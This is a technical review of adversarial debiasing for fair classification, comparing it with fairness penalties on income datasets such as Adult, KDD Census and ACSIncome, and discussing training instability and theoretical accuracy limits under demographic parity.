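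Training against an adversary that predicts sex from features can limit the parity gap of any classifier later built on those features. Madras and colleagues score the adversary as the share of women it identifies correctly plus the share of men it identifies correctly, minus 1. If the best possible adversary correctly identifies 80% of the women and 70% of the men, its score is 0.5, and no yes/no rule based on those features can have a parity gap above 50 percentage points. This is because any such rule's answers can be used as guesses about sex, swapping yes and no if necessary. The score of these guesses equals the rule's parity gap, and the best adversary scores at least as high.

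The same argument shows that if the adversary sees only the yes/no predictions, its best result equals the parity gap. Training against it then amounts to adding the parity gap to the loss. Madras and colleagues point out this equivalence with ordinary fairness penalties.

They also tested the two designs on health insurance records, with age over 70 as the protected attribute and equal error rates as the goal. After training against an adversary that saw only the outputs and labels, a separate network could predict the age group from the internal features with 78.7% accuracy, the same as with no fairness training. After LAFTR, its accuracy was 76.1%, compared with about 74% for always predicting the more common group. LAFTR was the fairest method on seven of ten new prediction tasks built on these features. This benefits an organisation that shares its features with others more than someone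 who needs a single income classifier, and Beutel and colleagues warn that the stricter condition may reduce accuracy.

### How the adversary's gradient changes the classifier

The most common way to train both networks is gradient reversal, which comes from work on making a classifier carry over from one kind of data to another. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), an extra layer sits between the features and the adversary. When data flow forwards, the layer changes nothing. When the gradient flows back, the layer multiplies it by −λ:

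Forwards: R(h) = h

Backwards: gradient → −λ × gradient

The adversary below the layer thus learns to guess better, while the features above it change to make guessing harder. One pass updates the whole network, and nobody has to choose K. Beutel and colleagues use this rule on Adult, and Han and colleagues chose it for their *FFB* benchmark because it made training more stable.

In the version from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), the gradient reversal layer multiplies the gradient by −1, and λ weights the adversary's whole loss instead. So with plain gradient steps, a small λ also slows the adversary's own learning.

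Zhang and colleagues use a more elaborate rule. At each step, the program moves the classifier's parameters W against this vector:

∇L_C − proj(∇L_C onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

The first term is the ordinary training update for accuracy. The second removes the part of that update that lies along the adversary's gradient, so that learning to predict income never also helps the adversary. The third, scaled by the fairness weight α, raises the adversary's loss.

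Suppose the classifier has two parameters, with ∇L_C = (2, 3), ∇L_A = (1, 0) and α = 1. Without the projection, the vector is (2, 3) − (1, 0) = (1, 3). Moving against it lowers the prediction loss at a rate of 11, but it also improves the adversary by lowering its loss at a rate of 1. Subtracting the projection, (2, 0), leaves (−1, 3). Now the prediction loss falls at a rate of 7 and the adversary's loss rises at a rate of 1.

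More generally, a small step of size η under the projection rule raises the adversary's loss by about ηα‖∇L_A‖², regardless of the prediction loss. With the plain objective, training can stop where the prediction and fairness gradients cancel, leaving some dependence, but under the projection rule any positive fairness weight α keeps changing the classifier until the adversary's gradient is zero. The projection then vanishes too, and the classifier can move back towards its most accurate, unequal predictions.

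Zhang and colleagues prove that their classifier satisfies the chosen fairness criterion if training converges. The proof relies on assumptions about the shape of the loss that, as they acknowledge, most neural networks don't meet. When accuracy and parity conflict, there is little reason to expect the training rule alone to converge. In practice, they had to make training converge by increasing α with the square root of the number of steps, t, and shrinking the step size in proportion to 1/t, so that the product of the two went to zero.

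### The first results on Adult

The early papers used different fairness criteria, although they are often cited together as evidence that adversarial debiasing reduces accuracy only slightly. Zhang and colleagues targeted equality of odds, which requires equal error rates for men and women with the same recorded label. Equality of opportunity requires this for only one of the two labels, and neither criterion requires equal shares of favourable predictions.

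| Study | The adversary reads | Criterion on Adult, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Storkey | Internal features | Demographic parity |
| Beutel and colleagues | Internal features | Parity or equality of opportunity, depending on the adversary's data |
| Zhang and colleagues | Score and recorded label | Equality of odds |
| Madras and colleagues | Internal features, plus the label for the last two criteria | Demographic parity, equality of odds and equality of opportunity in turn |

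In the best-known result, from Zhang and colleagues, adversarial debiasing lowered a logistic regression's accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5%. The share of low earners wrongly predicted to have high incomes rose from 2.5% to 6.5% for women and fell from 9.2% to 7.0% for men. For high earners, the final error rates were 44.6% for women and 43.5% for men. This is a good result for equality of odds. But the demographic parity gap, calculated from the counts in the paper, fell only from 17.2 points to 10.0, so the model lost 1.5 points of accuracy while closing less than half of the gap.

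Edwards and Storkey aimed for parity. They ran 100 random settings on each of five splits of the data. For each of many values of t, they picked the model with the highest value of accuracy minus t times the parity gap. Their method beat an earlier one, which sorted people into clusters that revealed little about sex, and the difference was statistically significant at most values of t. Increasing the adversary's weight narrowed the gap up to a point, then had little further effect.

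Beutel and colleagues showed that the adversary's training data determine which fairness criterion the classifier learns. If the adversary is trained on people from both income classes, preventing it from predicting their sex moves the classifier towards demographic parity. If it is trained only on high earners, the classifier's predictions can still differ by sex among lower earners, and the result is closer to equality of opportunity. Their unconstrained model had 82.33% accuracy and a parity gap of 19.1 points. As few as 500 people with a recorded sex, about 1.5% of the training data, were usually enough to clearly affect fairness.

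Madras and colleagues plotted accuracy against each of the three gaps, using the median of seven runs per setting. When the gaps were small, the models trained for a given criterion were the most accurate when compared on that criterion's gap. At larger gaps the ranking was inconsistent, which they attribute to unstable training.

### Why training fails

Zhang and colleagues describe adversarial training as "often touchy" and say that the wrong settings quickly make it diverge. Several separate problems cause this, and fixing one can make another worse.

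An adversary may be too weak to detect the dependence that remains. In the previous section's ten-person example, the mean-score penalty made the two groups' averages equal but left a parity gap of 40 points. The single S-curve adversary cannot detect this gap, because its best fit is w = 0 whenever the two averages match. It then predicts 50% for everyone, its loss is at the maximum, and it does not push the classifier to change. A more flexible network could correctly predict the sex of all ten people, since no man and woman in the example share a score.

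On Adult, Zhang and colleagues addressed this by sharpening the score before the adversary uses it. The raw output is multiplied by 1 + |c|, where c is a number the adversary learns, and put back through the S-curve. As |c| grows, the sharpened score gets closer to a plain yes or no, so a gap in decisions between groups shows up as a gap in their average scores. This works for yes/no predictions with a single cut-off, but there is no equally simple fix for internal features. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a stronger adversary may still recover what a weaker one missed, and suggests training against a series of increasingly strong ones. A fair test of the result requires at least a new adversary, trained after the classifier is finished.

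An adversary that is too strong also causes problems. The push on a woman's score is proportional to q, the probability that the adversary assigns to her being a man. If it is 99% sure that she is a woman, q is 0.01 and the push almost disappears, even though her features clearly reveal her sex. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and pausing the other networks when it fell below one such as 60%, which sometimes helped. On Adult, though, guessing "man" for everyone is right about 67% of the time, so an adversary that has learned nothing would stay above the lower threshold.

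Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026), in *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, instead train the features with a loss that is lowest when the adversary's estimate is 50%. For the woman at q = 0.01, the factor in the push is then 0.98 instead of 0.01. They also penalize the mean-score gap, so the method combines adversarial training with a fairness penalty. This leaves three weights to balance. They report that simple choices made training unstable, so they use a search procedure to set the weights.

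Unequal group sizes distort the adversary's guesses further. With two men for every woman, an adversary trained on log loss can do fairly well by favouring "man". Madras and colleagues avoided this by averaging its errors within each sex first. Beutel and colleagues gave their adversary equal numbers of men and women. This made results much more consistent across repeated runs and narrowed the gaps more, but it also reduced accuracy more.

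Even a well-matched pair of networks may never converge, because each update to one changes the problem the other is solving, as the second step in the six-person example showed. *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that jumps between local optima instead of settling on one. This instability also makes the fairness weight a less dependable control than it is for penalties, as Han and colleagues found in *FFB*.

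The last failure is collapse, in which the classifier gives everyone the same score. Even a strong adversary cannot infer sex from constant scores. Edwards and Storkey recognised this trivial solution from the start, and only the prediction loss discourages it. Once the scores are constant, the adversary contributes no gradient, but its gradient returns as soon as the classifier starts to separate high earners from low earners, since that also separates men from women. A large fairness weight can therefore keep the classifier stuck at constant scores. Collapse is easy to miss on KDD Census, where it lowers accuracy by only about one point.

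Begley and colleagues applied the method of Zhang and colleagues to the Adult dataset. For demographic parity by sex, it reached 83.15% accuracy with a parity gap of at most 0.5 points. For equality of odds, it reached 84.33% when the allowed difference was 2 points, but only 75.43% at 1 point, because the classifier had collapsed to a constant prediction. Each figure is the highest test accuracy among all the runs that met the limit, so the results show that adversarial debiasing can work very well on Adult but give little indication of how well a single run is likely to do.

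Their remedy is to keep a finished unconstrained model and train only a correction to its raw output:

New score = σ(raw output of the old model + correction)

Here σ is the S-curve. The corrected model starts from the old model's solution, which is already accurate. The best accuracies hardly changed, but results varied less across settings. The corrected model still had 83.53% accuracy at the 1-point limit, where the original method collapsed.

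### Fairlearn and AIF360

Two open-source Python toolkits, Fairlearn and AIF360 (AI Fairness 360), include versions of the method by Zhang and colleagues. In Fairlearn, the user supplies a network for the classifier and another for the adversary, or just a list of layer sizes, and chooses demographic parity or equality of odds. Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation*, the guide to this feature, gives fairly frank advice on training:

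- Use a single hidden layer, which its developers found easier to train on some tabular datasets, including Adult.
- Start with a low learning rate and reduce it over time, while raising α.
- Keep the two losses in balance, and check accuracy, the parity gap and the share of each prediction every few steps.
- Stop early once the results are good. The example stops if the gap is below 3 points, accuracy is above 80% and neither prediction makes up more than 99% of the total.

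The guide's own example on Adult shows why this advice is needed. With nearly default settings, the classifier predicted a high income for about 2% of women and 52% of men. (The guide reports the shares with a low-income prediction, 98% and 48%.) The parity gap was 49 points, more than twice that of a typical unconstrained model, so debiasing made the gap worse. After tuning, the gap was 12.7 points and accuracy was 80.1%, but training had overshot and reversed the gap, with a high income predicted for 26% of women and 13% of men. Training also ended without meeting the stopping rule. The example checks that rule against the test data, which a real study should avoid because it makes the final figures look better than they are.

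AIF360 requires fewer decisions from the user. By default, it trains a classifier with 200 hidden units for 50 passes through the data, in batches of 128, with an adversary weight of 0.1. The user sets this weight before training, and it stays fixed, whereas Fairlearn lets the user raise it during training. Setting the option "debias" to false trains the same classifier without the adversary, which provides the unconstrained model needed to calculate how much accuracy is lost to debiasing. The default weight does not guarantee a particular parity gap.

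### Matching the groups without an adversary

If the adversary only estimates dependence, another estimator could replace it. The kernel penalties from the previous section are one option, though Edwards and Storkey noted in 2015 that it was unclear when to prefer MMD over an adversary.

Gong, Lim and Inouye (2025), in *Expressive Score-Based Priors for Distribution Matching with Geometry-Preserving Regularization*, use a third approach. An encoder turns each record into a set of features with some random noise, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the record from those features and the person's sex. Another model, the prior, describes how the features of men and women combined are distributed. Training pulls each group's features towards this shared distribution, and if both groups match it, they also match each other.

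The prior is also learned, and this is the method's biggest difference from adversarial training. The prior and the encoder are still updated in turn, but both updates serve the same goal, because moving the prior closer to the current features also helps the encoder. An adversary's update instead makes the classifier's objective worse, and the classifier then has to recover.

Earlier versions used simple priors, such as a bell curve or a mix of several, which can distort the features forced to fit them. A flexible prior normally takes a lot of computation, because its density has to add up to 1 over all possible features. Gong and colleagues avoid calculating the density by showing that the encoder needs only its gradient, the direction in which features become more probable. A network can learn this gradient by removing noise from examples. Statisticians call the gradient the "score", which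 is unrelated to a classifier's score.

On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, the method brought the parity gap close to zero and was more accurate than LAFTR at the same gap. It also beat three other methods that don't use an adversary. Gong and colleagues present the comparison as a graph and attribute most of the improvement to the new prior. However, they also added a term that keeps distances between people's features similar to the distances between their original records, which may explain some of the improvement. LAFTR, from 2018, was the only adversarial method in the comparison. The result is good evidence that near-parity on Adult does not require an adversary, but it does not show how the method would compare with a well-tuned or anchored adversarial one.

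## How much accuracy does each method cost when both are run side by side?

In *Retiring ΔDP* (2023), Han and colleagues trained an unconstrained network, a penalised one and an adversarial one on the same data. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, accuracy was 85.52% for the unconstrained network, 85.03% for the penalised one and 76.34% for the adversarial one. The penalised network was more accurate than the adversarial one but had a much larger parity gap, 15.58 points compared with 0.31.

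All three models use the same four-layer classifier. The penalty is the mean-score gap, and the adversary takes the classifier's score as input, as in the design by Louppe and colleagues. Each figure is an average over ten random splits of the data. Han and colleagues fixed the length of training in advance, because no single rule identifies the best model when there are two goals. The unconstrained and penalised networks trained for 10 passes through the data, and the adversarial one trained for 40. Without an unconstrained network trained for 40 passes, we cannot tell whether the longer training affected accuracy by itself.

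| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy, unconstrained (%) | Accuracy, penalty (%) | Accuracy, adversary (%) | Parity gap, unconstrained | Parity gap, penalty | Parity gap, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 85.52 | 85.03 | 76.34 | 21.84 | 15.58 | 0.31 |
| Adult, race | 85.54 | 85.31 | 80.03 | 19.27 | 14.18 | 3.89 |
| KDD Census, sex | 94.84 | 94.45 | 93.66 | 4.75 | 1.38 | 0.35 |
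| KDD Census, race | 94.94 | 94.81 | 93.72 | 2.64 | 1.61 | 0.14 |
| ACSIncome, sex | 81.78 | 80.93 | 78.42 | 9.14 | 2.10 | 0.32 |
| ACSIncome, race | 81.80 | 81.15 | 77.72 | 9.57 | 3.11 | 0.45 |
| ACSEmployment, sex | 81.78 | 81.57 | 77.71 | 5.49 | 1.02 | 1.15 |

The unconstrained and penalised accuracies vary little across the ten splits, with standard deviations of at most 0.22 points. The adversary's accuracies have standard deviations ranging from 0.17 points on KDD Census by sex to 3.59 on ACSEmployment.

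The next table converts the paper's relative falls in accuracy to percentage points. It also shows how much of the parity gap each method closed and how much of the unconstrained network's lead over majority-class accuracy each method kept. These figures are calculated from the published averages and the class balance of the dataset versions that Han and colleagues describe.

| Dataset and attribute | Cost, penalty (points) | Cost, adversary (points) | Gap closed, penalty | Gap closed, adversary | Lead kept, penalty | Lead kept, adversary |
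|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.49 | 9.18 | 29% | 99% | 95% | 11% |
| Adult, race | 0.23 | 5.51 | 26% | 80% | 98% | 47% |
| KDD Census, sex | 0.39 | 1.18 | 71% | 93% | 59% | none |
| KDD Census, race | 0.13 | 1.22 | 39% | 95% | 88% | none |
| ACSIncome, sex | 0.85 | 3.36 | 77% | 96% | 95% | 82% |
| ACSIncome, race | 0.65 | 4.08 | 68% | 95% | 97% | 78% |
| ACSEmployment, sex | 0.21 | 4.07 | 81% | 79% | 99% | 84% |

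### The two methods stop at different gaps

The fairness penalty never lowered accuracy by more than 0.85 points, while adversarial training lowered it by between 1.18 and 9.18 points. But on Adult the penalty closed less than a third of the demographic parity gap, so the two methods' accuracy losses correspond to different reductions in the gap, and closing the last part of a gap usually lowers accuracy the most.

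The two methods ended at about the same parity gap only on ACSEmployment, where the penalty lowered accuracy by 0.21 points and the adversary lowered it by 4.07. The match is imperfect, because the penalty left a distribution gap of 3.30 points and the adversary left one of 0.97. The adversary's accuracy varied widely between splits, but its average precision barely changed (81.39%, with a standard deviation of 0.36). Average precision depends only on how a model ranks people, so the ranking was stable, and the variation in accuracy probably came from where the scores fell relative to the 0.5 cut-off. A better cut-off might recover some of the four points, but probably not all of them, since the penalised network's average precision was about 3 points higher.

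For the other six cases, we can make a rough comparison by mixing the adversarial and unconstrained models. Suppose a program sends a random 29% of people in Adult to the adversarial model and the rest to the unconstrained one. If men receive positive predictions at a higher rate than women in both models, the mixture's parity gap is 0.71 × 21.84 + 0.29 × 0.31, or about 15.6 points, the same as the penalised network's. The mixture's accuracy is 85.52 − 0.29 × 9.18, or about 82.9%, which is about 2 points below the penalised network's 85.03%. By the same calculation, the penalised network is also more accurate in the other five cases, and each time it loses less than half as much accuracy as the mixture.

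This comparison may slightly understate the adversary's performance, because an adversary trained with a lower fairness weight might do better than a random mixture. Han and colleagues tested weights from 0 to 1 for the penalty and from 10 to 180 for the adversary, and plotted accuracy against the distribution gap. The penalty was generally more accurate at the same gap, but only the adversary reached the smallest gaps. They conclude that researchers have underestimated the tension between fairness and accuracy, since the penalty lost little accuracy but did not achieve parity, while the adversary achieved it with a large loss of accuracy. That conclusion depends on the penalty being unable to reach smaller gaps, and they did not try penalty weights above 1.

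### How much of the lead over the baseline survives

Most people in the Adult dataset do not have a high income, so a model's accuracy lead over always predicting the majority class equals its correct high-income predictions minus its incorrect ones, as a share of everyone. With sex as the protected attribute, the adversarial model's lead is only 1.1 points. If four out of five of its high-income predictions were correct, it made that prediction for only about 1.9% of people, although 24.8% have a high income. Its parity gap of 0.31 points is therefore mostly the result of predicting a high income for so few people.

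The ABPC results in the same paper point to the same problem. ABPC is the area between the two groups' density curves, and squeezing the scores together does not change it. On Adult by sex, it was 98.6 points out of a possible 200 for the unconstrained network and 87.9 for the adversarial one, with a standard deviation of 43.2 across splits. The mean-score gap, however, fell from 25.93 points to 0.56. In many runs, the adversarial model probably squeezed all the scores into a narrow range while men's and women's scores remained partly separate within it. With race as the protected attribute, ABPC fell from 64.7 to 21.3, so the two groups' scores did come to overlap more. That model also kept nearly half of its lead.

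On KDD Census, the adversarial models were 93.66% accurate with sex as the protected attribute and 93.72% with race, slightly below the 93.88% achieved by always predicting a low income. The exact baseline depends on which records a study keeps. *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* (2022) reports 15.11 low earners for each high earner, which puts the baseline at 93.79%, still above both models. On average, then, these models' predictions of a high income were wrong more often than right.

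The adversarial model's scores on KDD Census still rank people by income better than chance. With sex as the protected attribute, average precision was 99.45% for the unconstrained network and 98.62% for the adversarial one. Values this high would be very hard to reconcile with 95% accuracy if high income were the positive label, so low income probably is, as it is in *FFB*. A random ranking would then score about 93.9%. The adversarial model therefore kept 85% of the unconstrained network's lead over a random ranking, and 93% when the protected attribute was race. An organisation that wanted to pick the 10,000 people most likely to have high incomes could still use this ranking, even though the model is useless with a cut-off of 0.5.

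Changing the cut-off would require measuring the parity gap again. The distribution gap by sex was only 0.45 points, but that is an average over every cut-off from 0 to 1. If almost everyone's score is close to one end of the scale, the two groups can differ substantially at the few cut-offs that matter while the average stays small.

The adversary did much better on the American Community Survey data. On ACSIncome, it closed about 95% of the gap and kept around 80% of its lead over the baseline. The figures in the table assume the full nationwide dataset, the size Han and colleagues state. The smaller version they use in *FFB* has 70 people above the income line for every 100 below it, which gives a baseline of 58.8%. If the 2023 comparison used that version, the adversary kept 85% of its lead for sex and 82% for race. Either way, it came close to parity on this dataset and still worked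 as a classifier.

### Penalties that go further

More recent results show that a penalty can get close to parity on Adult. In their December 2025 paper on the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, Liu and colleagues compared five penalties over ten splits, using a network with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 64 units. They chose the fairness weights by cross-validation on the training data. They also ran adversarial debiasing, but only on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute. Each cell in the table gives accuracy in per cent, followed by the parity gap in points.

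| Model | Adult, sex | Adult, race | ACSIncome, sex | ACSIncome, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 85.63 / 16.52 | 84.42 / 13.47 | 82.04 / 10.26 | 81.23 / 10.06 |
| Mean-score gap | 82.42 / 1.29 | 83.64 / 2.45 | 81.32 / 0.96 | 81.25 / 0.56 |
| MMD | 81.90 / 2.47 | 83.12 / 2.58 | 80.93 / 2.45 | 80.22 / 1.45 |
| HSIC | 82.89 / 2.66 | 84.98 / 7.90 | 81.40 / 1.54 | 81.41 / 1.04 |
| Mutual information | 81.81 / 0.71 | 82.13 / 1.53 | 80.03 / 0.35 | 80.27 / 0.37 |
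| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.31 / 2.42 | 83.53 / 2.16 | 81.86 / 0.77 | 80.78 / 0.81 |
| Adversary | 81.58 / 16.3 | – | – | – |

On Adult by sex, the five penalties closed between 84% and 96% of the gap and lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 3.8 points. The penalized classifiers kept 63% to 78% of the unconstrained network's lead over the baseline, so they were still selecting people and were mostly right about them. The mean-score penalty, which left most of the gap in the 2023 comparison, closed 92% of it here and lowered accuracy by 3.21 points. This is strong evidence that the earlier result reflects how heavily Han and colleagues applied the penalty, not a limit on what it can do.

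No penalty was best throughout. Mutual information left the smallest gap in all four columns, but it was also the least accurate, or nearly so. Cauchy-Schwarz was the most accurate in both columns for sex. On ACSIncome by sex, it cut the gap from 10.26 points to 0.77 and lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.94, so the true loss could easily be a point. Liu and colleagues also prefer this penalty for its equal-opportunity results, which accuracy and the parity gap do not measure.

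With HSIC, accuracy on Adult rose from 84.42% to 84.98% in the race experiments, but the unconstrained baseline there looks too low. An unconstrained network is trained the same way whichever groups are compared afterwards, so its accuracy should be about the same for sex and race. In the comparison by Han and colleagues it is, at 85.52% and 85.54%. In this one it is 85.63% for sex and 84.42% for race, a difference well beyond the standard deviations of about 0.3 points. If the race experiments had a weaker unconstrained network, they understate the loss of accuracy. Measured against 85.63%, HSIC lowers accuracy by 0.65 points instead of raising it by 0.56, and the mean-score penalty lowers it by 1.99 points instead of 0.78. ACSIncome has the same problem on a smaller scale, and there the mean-score penalty for race appears not to reduce accuracy at all. The race experiments may instead have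 used slightly different features, in which case the published baseline is the right one. Given this uncertainty, these figures are weak evidence that parity by race can be achieved without losing accuracy.

The adversary's result is the reverse of the one from 2023. Its parity gap averaged 16.3 points, practically the same as with no debiasing, but it lost 4 points of accuracy. The gap had a standard deviation of 7.5 points, so gaps of 9 points in one run and 24 in another would not be unusual. Someone who trained this model once might conclude that adversarial debiasing halves the gap on Adult, or that it makes the gap much worse.

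### Two more adversarial results on Adult

Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, repeated adversarial debiasing far more often. They ran five-fold cross-validation with each of 50 random seeds, giving 250 results per method. Their classifier is XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees instead of using a neural network, and the adversary is a logistic regression. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, accuracy fell by 2.34 points, from 80.36% to 78.02%.

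The study measures fairness as the share of women predicted to have a high income divided by the share of men. It adjusted the adversary's weight until this ratio was close to 1, and it averaged 1.03. The paper calls a ratio of 1 equalised odds, but it is demographic parity. The unconstrained model had a ratio of 0.0000, so it predicted a high income for essentially no women. We cannot turn these ratios into parity gaps without knowing what share of men each model selected, because a ratio of 1.03 is consistent with selecting about 20% of each sex or about 1%.

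The unconstrained accuracy of 80.4% is also unusual. It is about 5 points below the typical figure for Adult, probably because the study prepared the data with AIF360's procedure, which may discard useful detail. Always predicting a low income is right about 76% of the time, so the unconstrained model was only about 4 points better than that. The adversary lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, which is more than half of that advantage, though much less than the 9.2-point drop in the comparison by Han and colleagues.

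The repetitions make the average loss of accuracy very precise, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.07 points on the adversarial model's accuracy, but single runs vary much more. If the calculation treated all 250 results as independent, the standard deviation was about 0.6 points for accuracy and 0.19 for the ratio. With an average ratio of 1.03, many individual models would then have ratios below 0.85 or above 1.2.

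CDEI, the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, ran both methods on Adult around 2020 and ranked them in the opposite order from the 2023 comparison. Adversarial training had higher accuracy and a smaller parity gap than the fairness penalty. The unconstrained model had 85.3% accuracy and a parity gap of 19.3 points by sex. A mutual-information penalty, from the version of Kamishima's method in AIF360, lowered accuracy to 80.6% and left a gap of 5.9 points. The centre's own version of the adversarial method by Zhang and colleagues had 83.4% accuracy and a gap of 2.5 points, with little tuning.

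Here the penalty was the method that partly collapsed. Plots of the scores showed that it had squeezed both sexes' scores towards zero, so the model was closer to predicting a high income for nobody. Liu and colleagues also used a mutual-information penalty, but they got a smaller gap (0.71 points) and higher accuracy (81.81%) than the centre did. The centre's result is therefore better evidence about its own implementation than about this kind of penalty. Its adversarial result is less certain too, because it gives one figure per method with no spread across runs, and especially because it found adversarial training unstable when the target was equal error rates.

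### Comparing at matched parity

We can use these results together to compare models that ended at roughly the same parity gap, although the two figures in most comparisons come from different studies.

| Dataset and attribute | Penalty | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex, gap below 1 point | 81.81% at 0.71 (Liu and colleagues) | 76.34% at 0.31 (Han and colleagues) |
| Adult, sex, gap near 2.5 points | 81.90% to 83.31% at 2.42 to 2.66 (Liu and colleagues) | 83.4% at 2.5 (CDEI) |
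| ACSIncome, sex | 80.03% at 0.35 (Liu and colleagues) | 78.42% at 0.32 (Han and colleagues) |
| ACSIncome, race | 80.27% at 0.37 (Liu and colleagues) | 77.72% at 0.45 (Han and colleagues) |
| ACSEmployment, sex | 81.57% at 1.02 (Han and colleagues) | 77.71% at 1.15 (Han and colleagues) |

The fairness penalty gives higher accuracy than adversarial training in four of the five rows, by 1.6 to 5.5 points. In the fifth, Adult with a demographic parity gap near 2.5 points, the methods are about equal. The unconstrained models in each row are within about 0.6 points of each other, so differences in baseline accuracy do not explain the penalty's leads. The 1.6-point lead on ACSIncome is less convincing than the other three because the two studies may have used different versions of the dataset.

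The comparison in the first row is the least certain, because the best adversarial run by Begley and colleagues reached 83.15% accuracy at that level of parity, higher than the penalty method in that row. But that was the best of many runs, while the penalty figures are averages over ten splits and so are closer to what a user should expect.

The published adversarial results on Adult by sex include one model that reached parity by selecting almost nobody, one that left the gap unchanged, and two that came close to parity and lost around two points of accuracy. Differences in the fairness weight probably explain much of this variation. Liu and colleagues tried adversary weights from 0.5 to 3.5, while the trade-off curves by Han and colleagues used weights from 10 to 180. If the two programs scale the adversary's loss in the same way, the lower weights may be too weak to close the gap, and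 the higher ones strong enough to push the classifier towards constant scores. But a weak adversary alone would not explain losing 4 points of accuracy with no gain in parity, so unstable training probably also played a part. Nobody has yet run one program across both ranges to check.

The 9-point loss on Adult is therefore a poor estimate of the accuracy lost to parity, even for adversarial debiasing, but it does show how poorly the method can perform without careful tuning. Penalties have been more predictable. When Liu and colleagues ran five of them on the same task, the accuracy losses were within 1.5 points of each other.

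The best way to compare the families would be to plot full trade-off curves for both in a single study, with many weights and repeated runs. One obstacle is that every point on a curve normally means training another model. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, reduce this work for penalties. They train one network with two sets of parameters, ω₁ for accuracy and ω₂ for accuracy plus a small mean-score gap. At each training step, the program picks a random α between 0 and 1 and trains the blend

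θ = (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂

with α also serving as the fairness weight. After training, the user can choose any α and get a model with that balance. Training took 36% longer on average than training one ordinary model, and the resulting curve was about as good as one made from 20 separately trained networks.

On Adult and KDD Census, some of the blends were at least as accurate as the unconstrained network and had a smaller gap. This fits the small accuracy losses from partial debiasing in the 2023 comparison, and suggests that the first part of the gap may be removable without losing accuracy. However, the study measures the gap in mean scores, which can shrink without changing who gets a positive prediction. The blends also come from a network with twice as many parameters to train, which may improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to fairness.

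*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, November 2026) combines a parity penalty with "adversarial training" on Adult, but it doesn't compare the two methods covered here. In that paper, the term means training on inputs that an attacker has altered, not training against a second network that predicts sex. The results do offer some support for the view that penalties are controllable. The study set five limits on the parity gap for each combination of two kinds of classifier and four attack strengths. In all eight combinations, the parity gap and accuracy, averaged over three seeds, both increased with each looser limit.

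Even the 2 to 4 points of accuracy lost with penalties on Adult may be more than parity requires. CDEI also tested a third approach that acts during training. It treats parity as a constraint and solves a series of reweighted classification problems to meet it. This model lost 1.5 points of accuracy, ending at 83.8% with a parity gap of 1.3 points. The mean-score penalty of Liu and colleagues left the same gap but reduced accuracy by 3.2 points.

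## How much of the cost is unavoidable?

On Adult, adversarial debiasing came close to parity while losing about 2 percentage points of accuracy in some studies and 9 in another. If a 2-point loss was possible, parity alone cannot explain a 9-point loss. To judge how much of a method's loss is avoidable, we need to know the highest accuracy any classifier could reach under the same parity requirement.

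### A limit set by base rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a limit that applies to every classifier that satisfies demographic parity, whatever the training method:

Men's error rate + women's error rate ≥ difference between their base rates

The proof only requires counting. Suppose 31% of a group have high incomes and a classifier predicts yes for 20% of the group. Even if every yes is correct, the classifier misses 11% of the group. In general, a group with base rate b and a share r of yes predictions has an error rate of at least |b − r|. Under parity, r is the same for both groups, so

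Sum of error rates ≥ |b(men) − r| + |r − b(women)| ≥ |b(men) − b(women)|

The last step holds because the distance between two numbers is never more than the sum of their distances from a third. If the classifier leaves a parity gap, the limit falls by the size of that gap.

In the version of Adult that Zhao and Gordon use, the base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so the limit is 19.7%. Their unconstrained network has an overall error rate of 15.7%. The sum and difference of the group error rates in the paper give rates of about 19.5% for men and 8.0% for women, which add up to 27.5%, well above the limit. The theorem therefore doesn't imply any loss of accuracy on Adult.

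Parity can still lower a real classifier's accuracy. The theorem counts only the errors that parity would force on an otherwise perfect classifier, and real classifiers make many errors anyway. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) gives the exact minimum error under parity, including when the records determine everyone's income. In that case, the best classifier under parity would predict high income for all high earners and, wrongly, for another 19.7% of women. Women are 32.7% of the people, so 6.4% of all predictions would be wrong. Parity would therefore allow 93.6% accuracy if the records were that informative, but no classifier in these studies gets near that on Adult.

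The difference in base rates is also a poor guide to how much parity reduces accuracy when the records don't determine income with certainty. Suppose every man has a 40% chance of a high income and every woman a 10% chance. The most accurate classifier predicts no for everyone, which already satisfies parity, so parity doesn't reduce accuracy despite the 30-point difference in base rates. Now suppose every man has a 30% chance, while half of the women have a 60% chance and the other half have none. The base rates are equal, but the most accurate classifier predicts yes for half of the women and none of the men, so parity reduces accuracy.

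### Zhao and Gordon's experiment on Adult

Zhao and Gordon also trained an adversary at four weights. The adversary took the classifier's last hidden layer as input, and all other settings stayed the same. The last column of the table shows the limit after subtracting the remaining parity gap.

| Adversary weight | Accuracy (%) | Parity gap (points) | Sum of error rates (%) | Limit on the sum (%) |
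|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 18.9 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 84.1 | 19.0 | 27.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 83.8 | 11.3 | 28.6 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 83.4 | 3.2 | 29.5 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 79.9 | 2.8 | 36.0 | 16.9 |

The sum of the error rates rises with the adversary's weight, which the paper presents as confirmation of the theory. The direction matches the theory, but every sum is at least 13 points above its lower limit, so the limit cannot have caused the increase.

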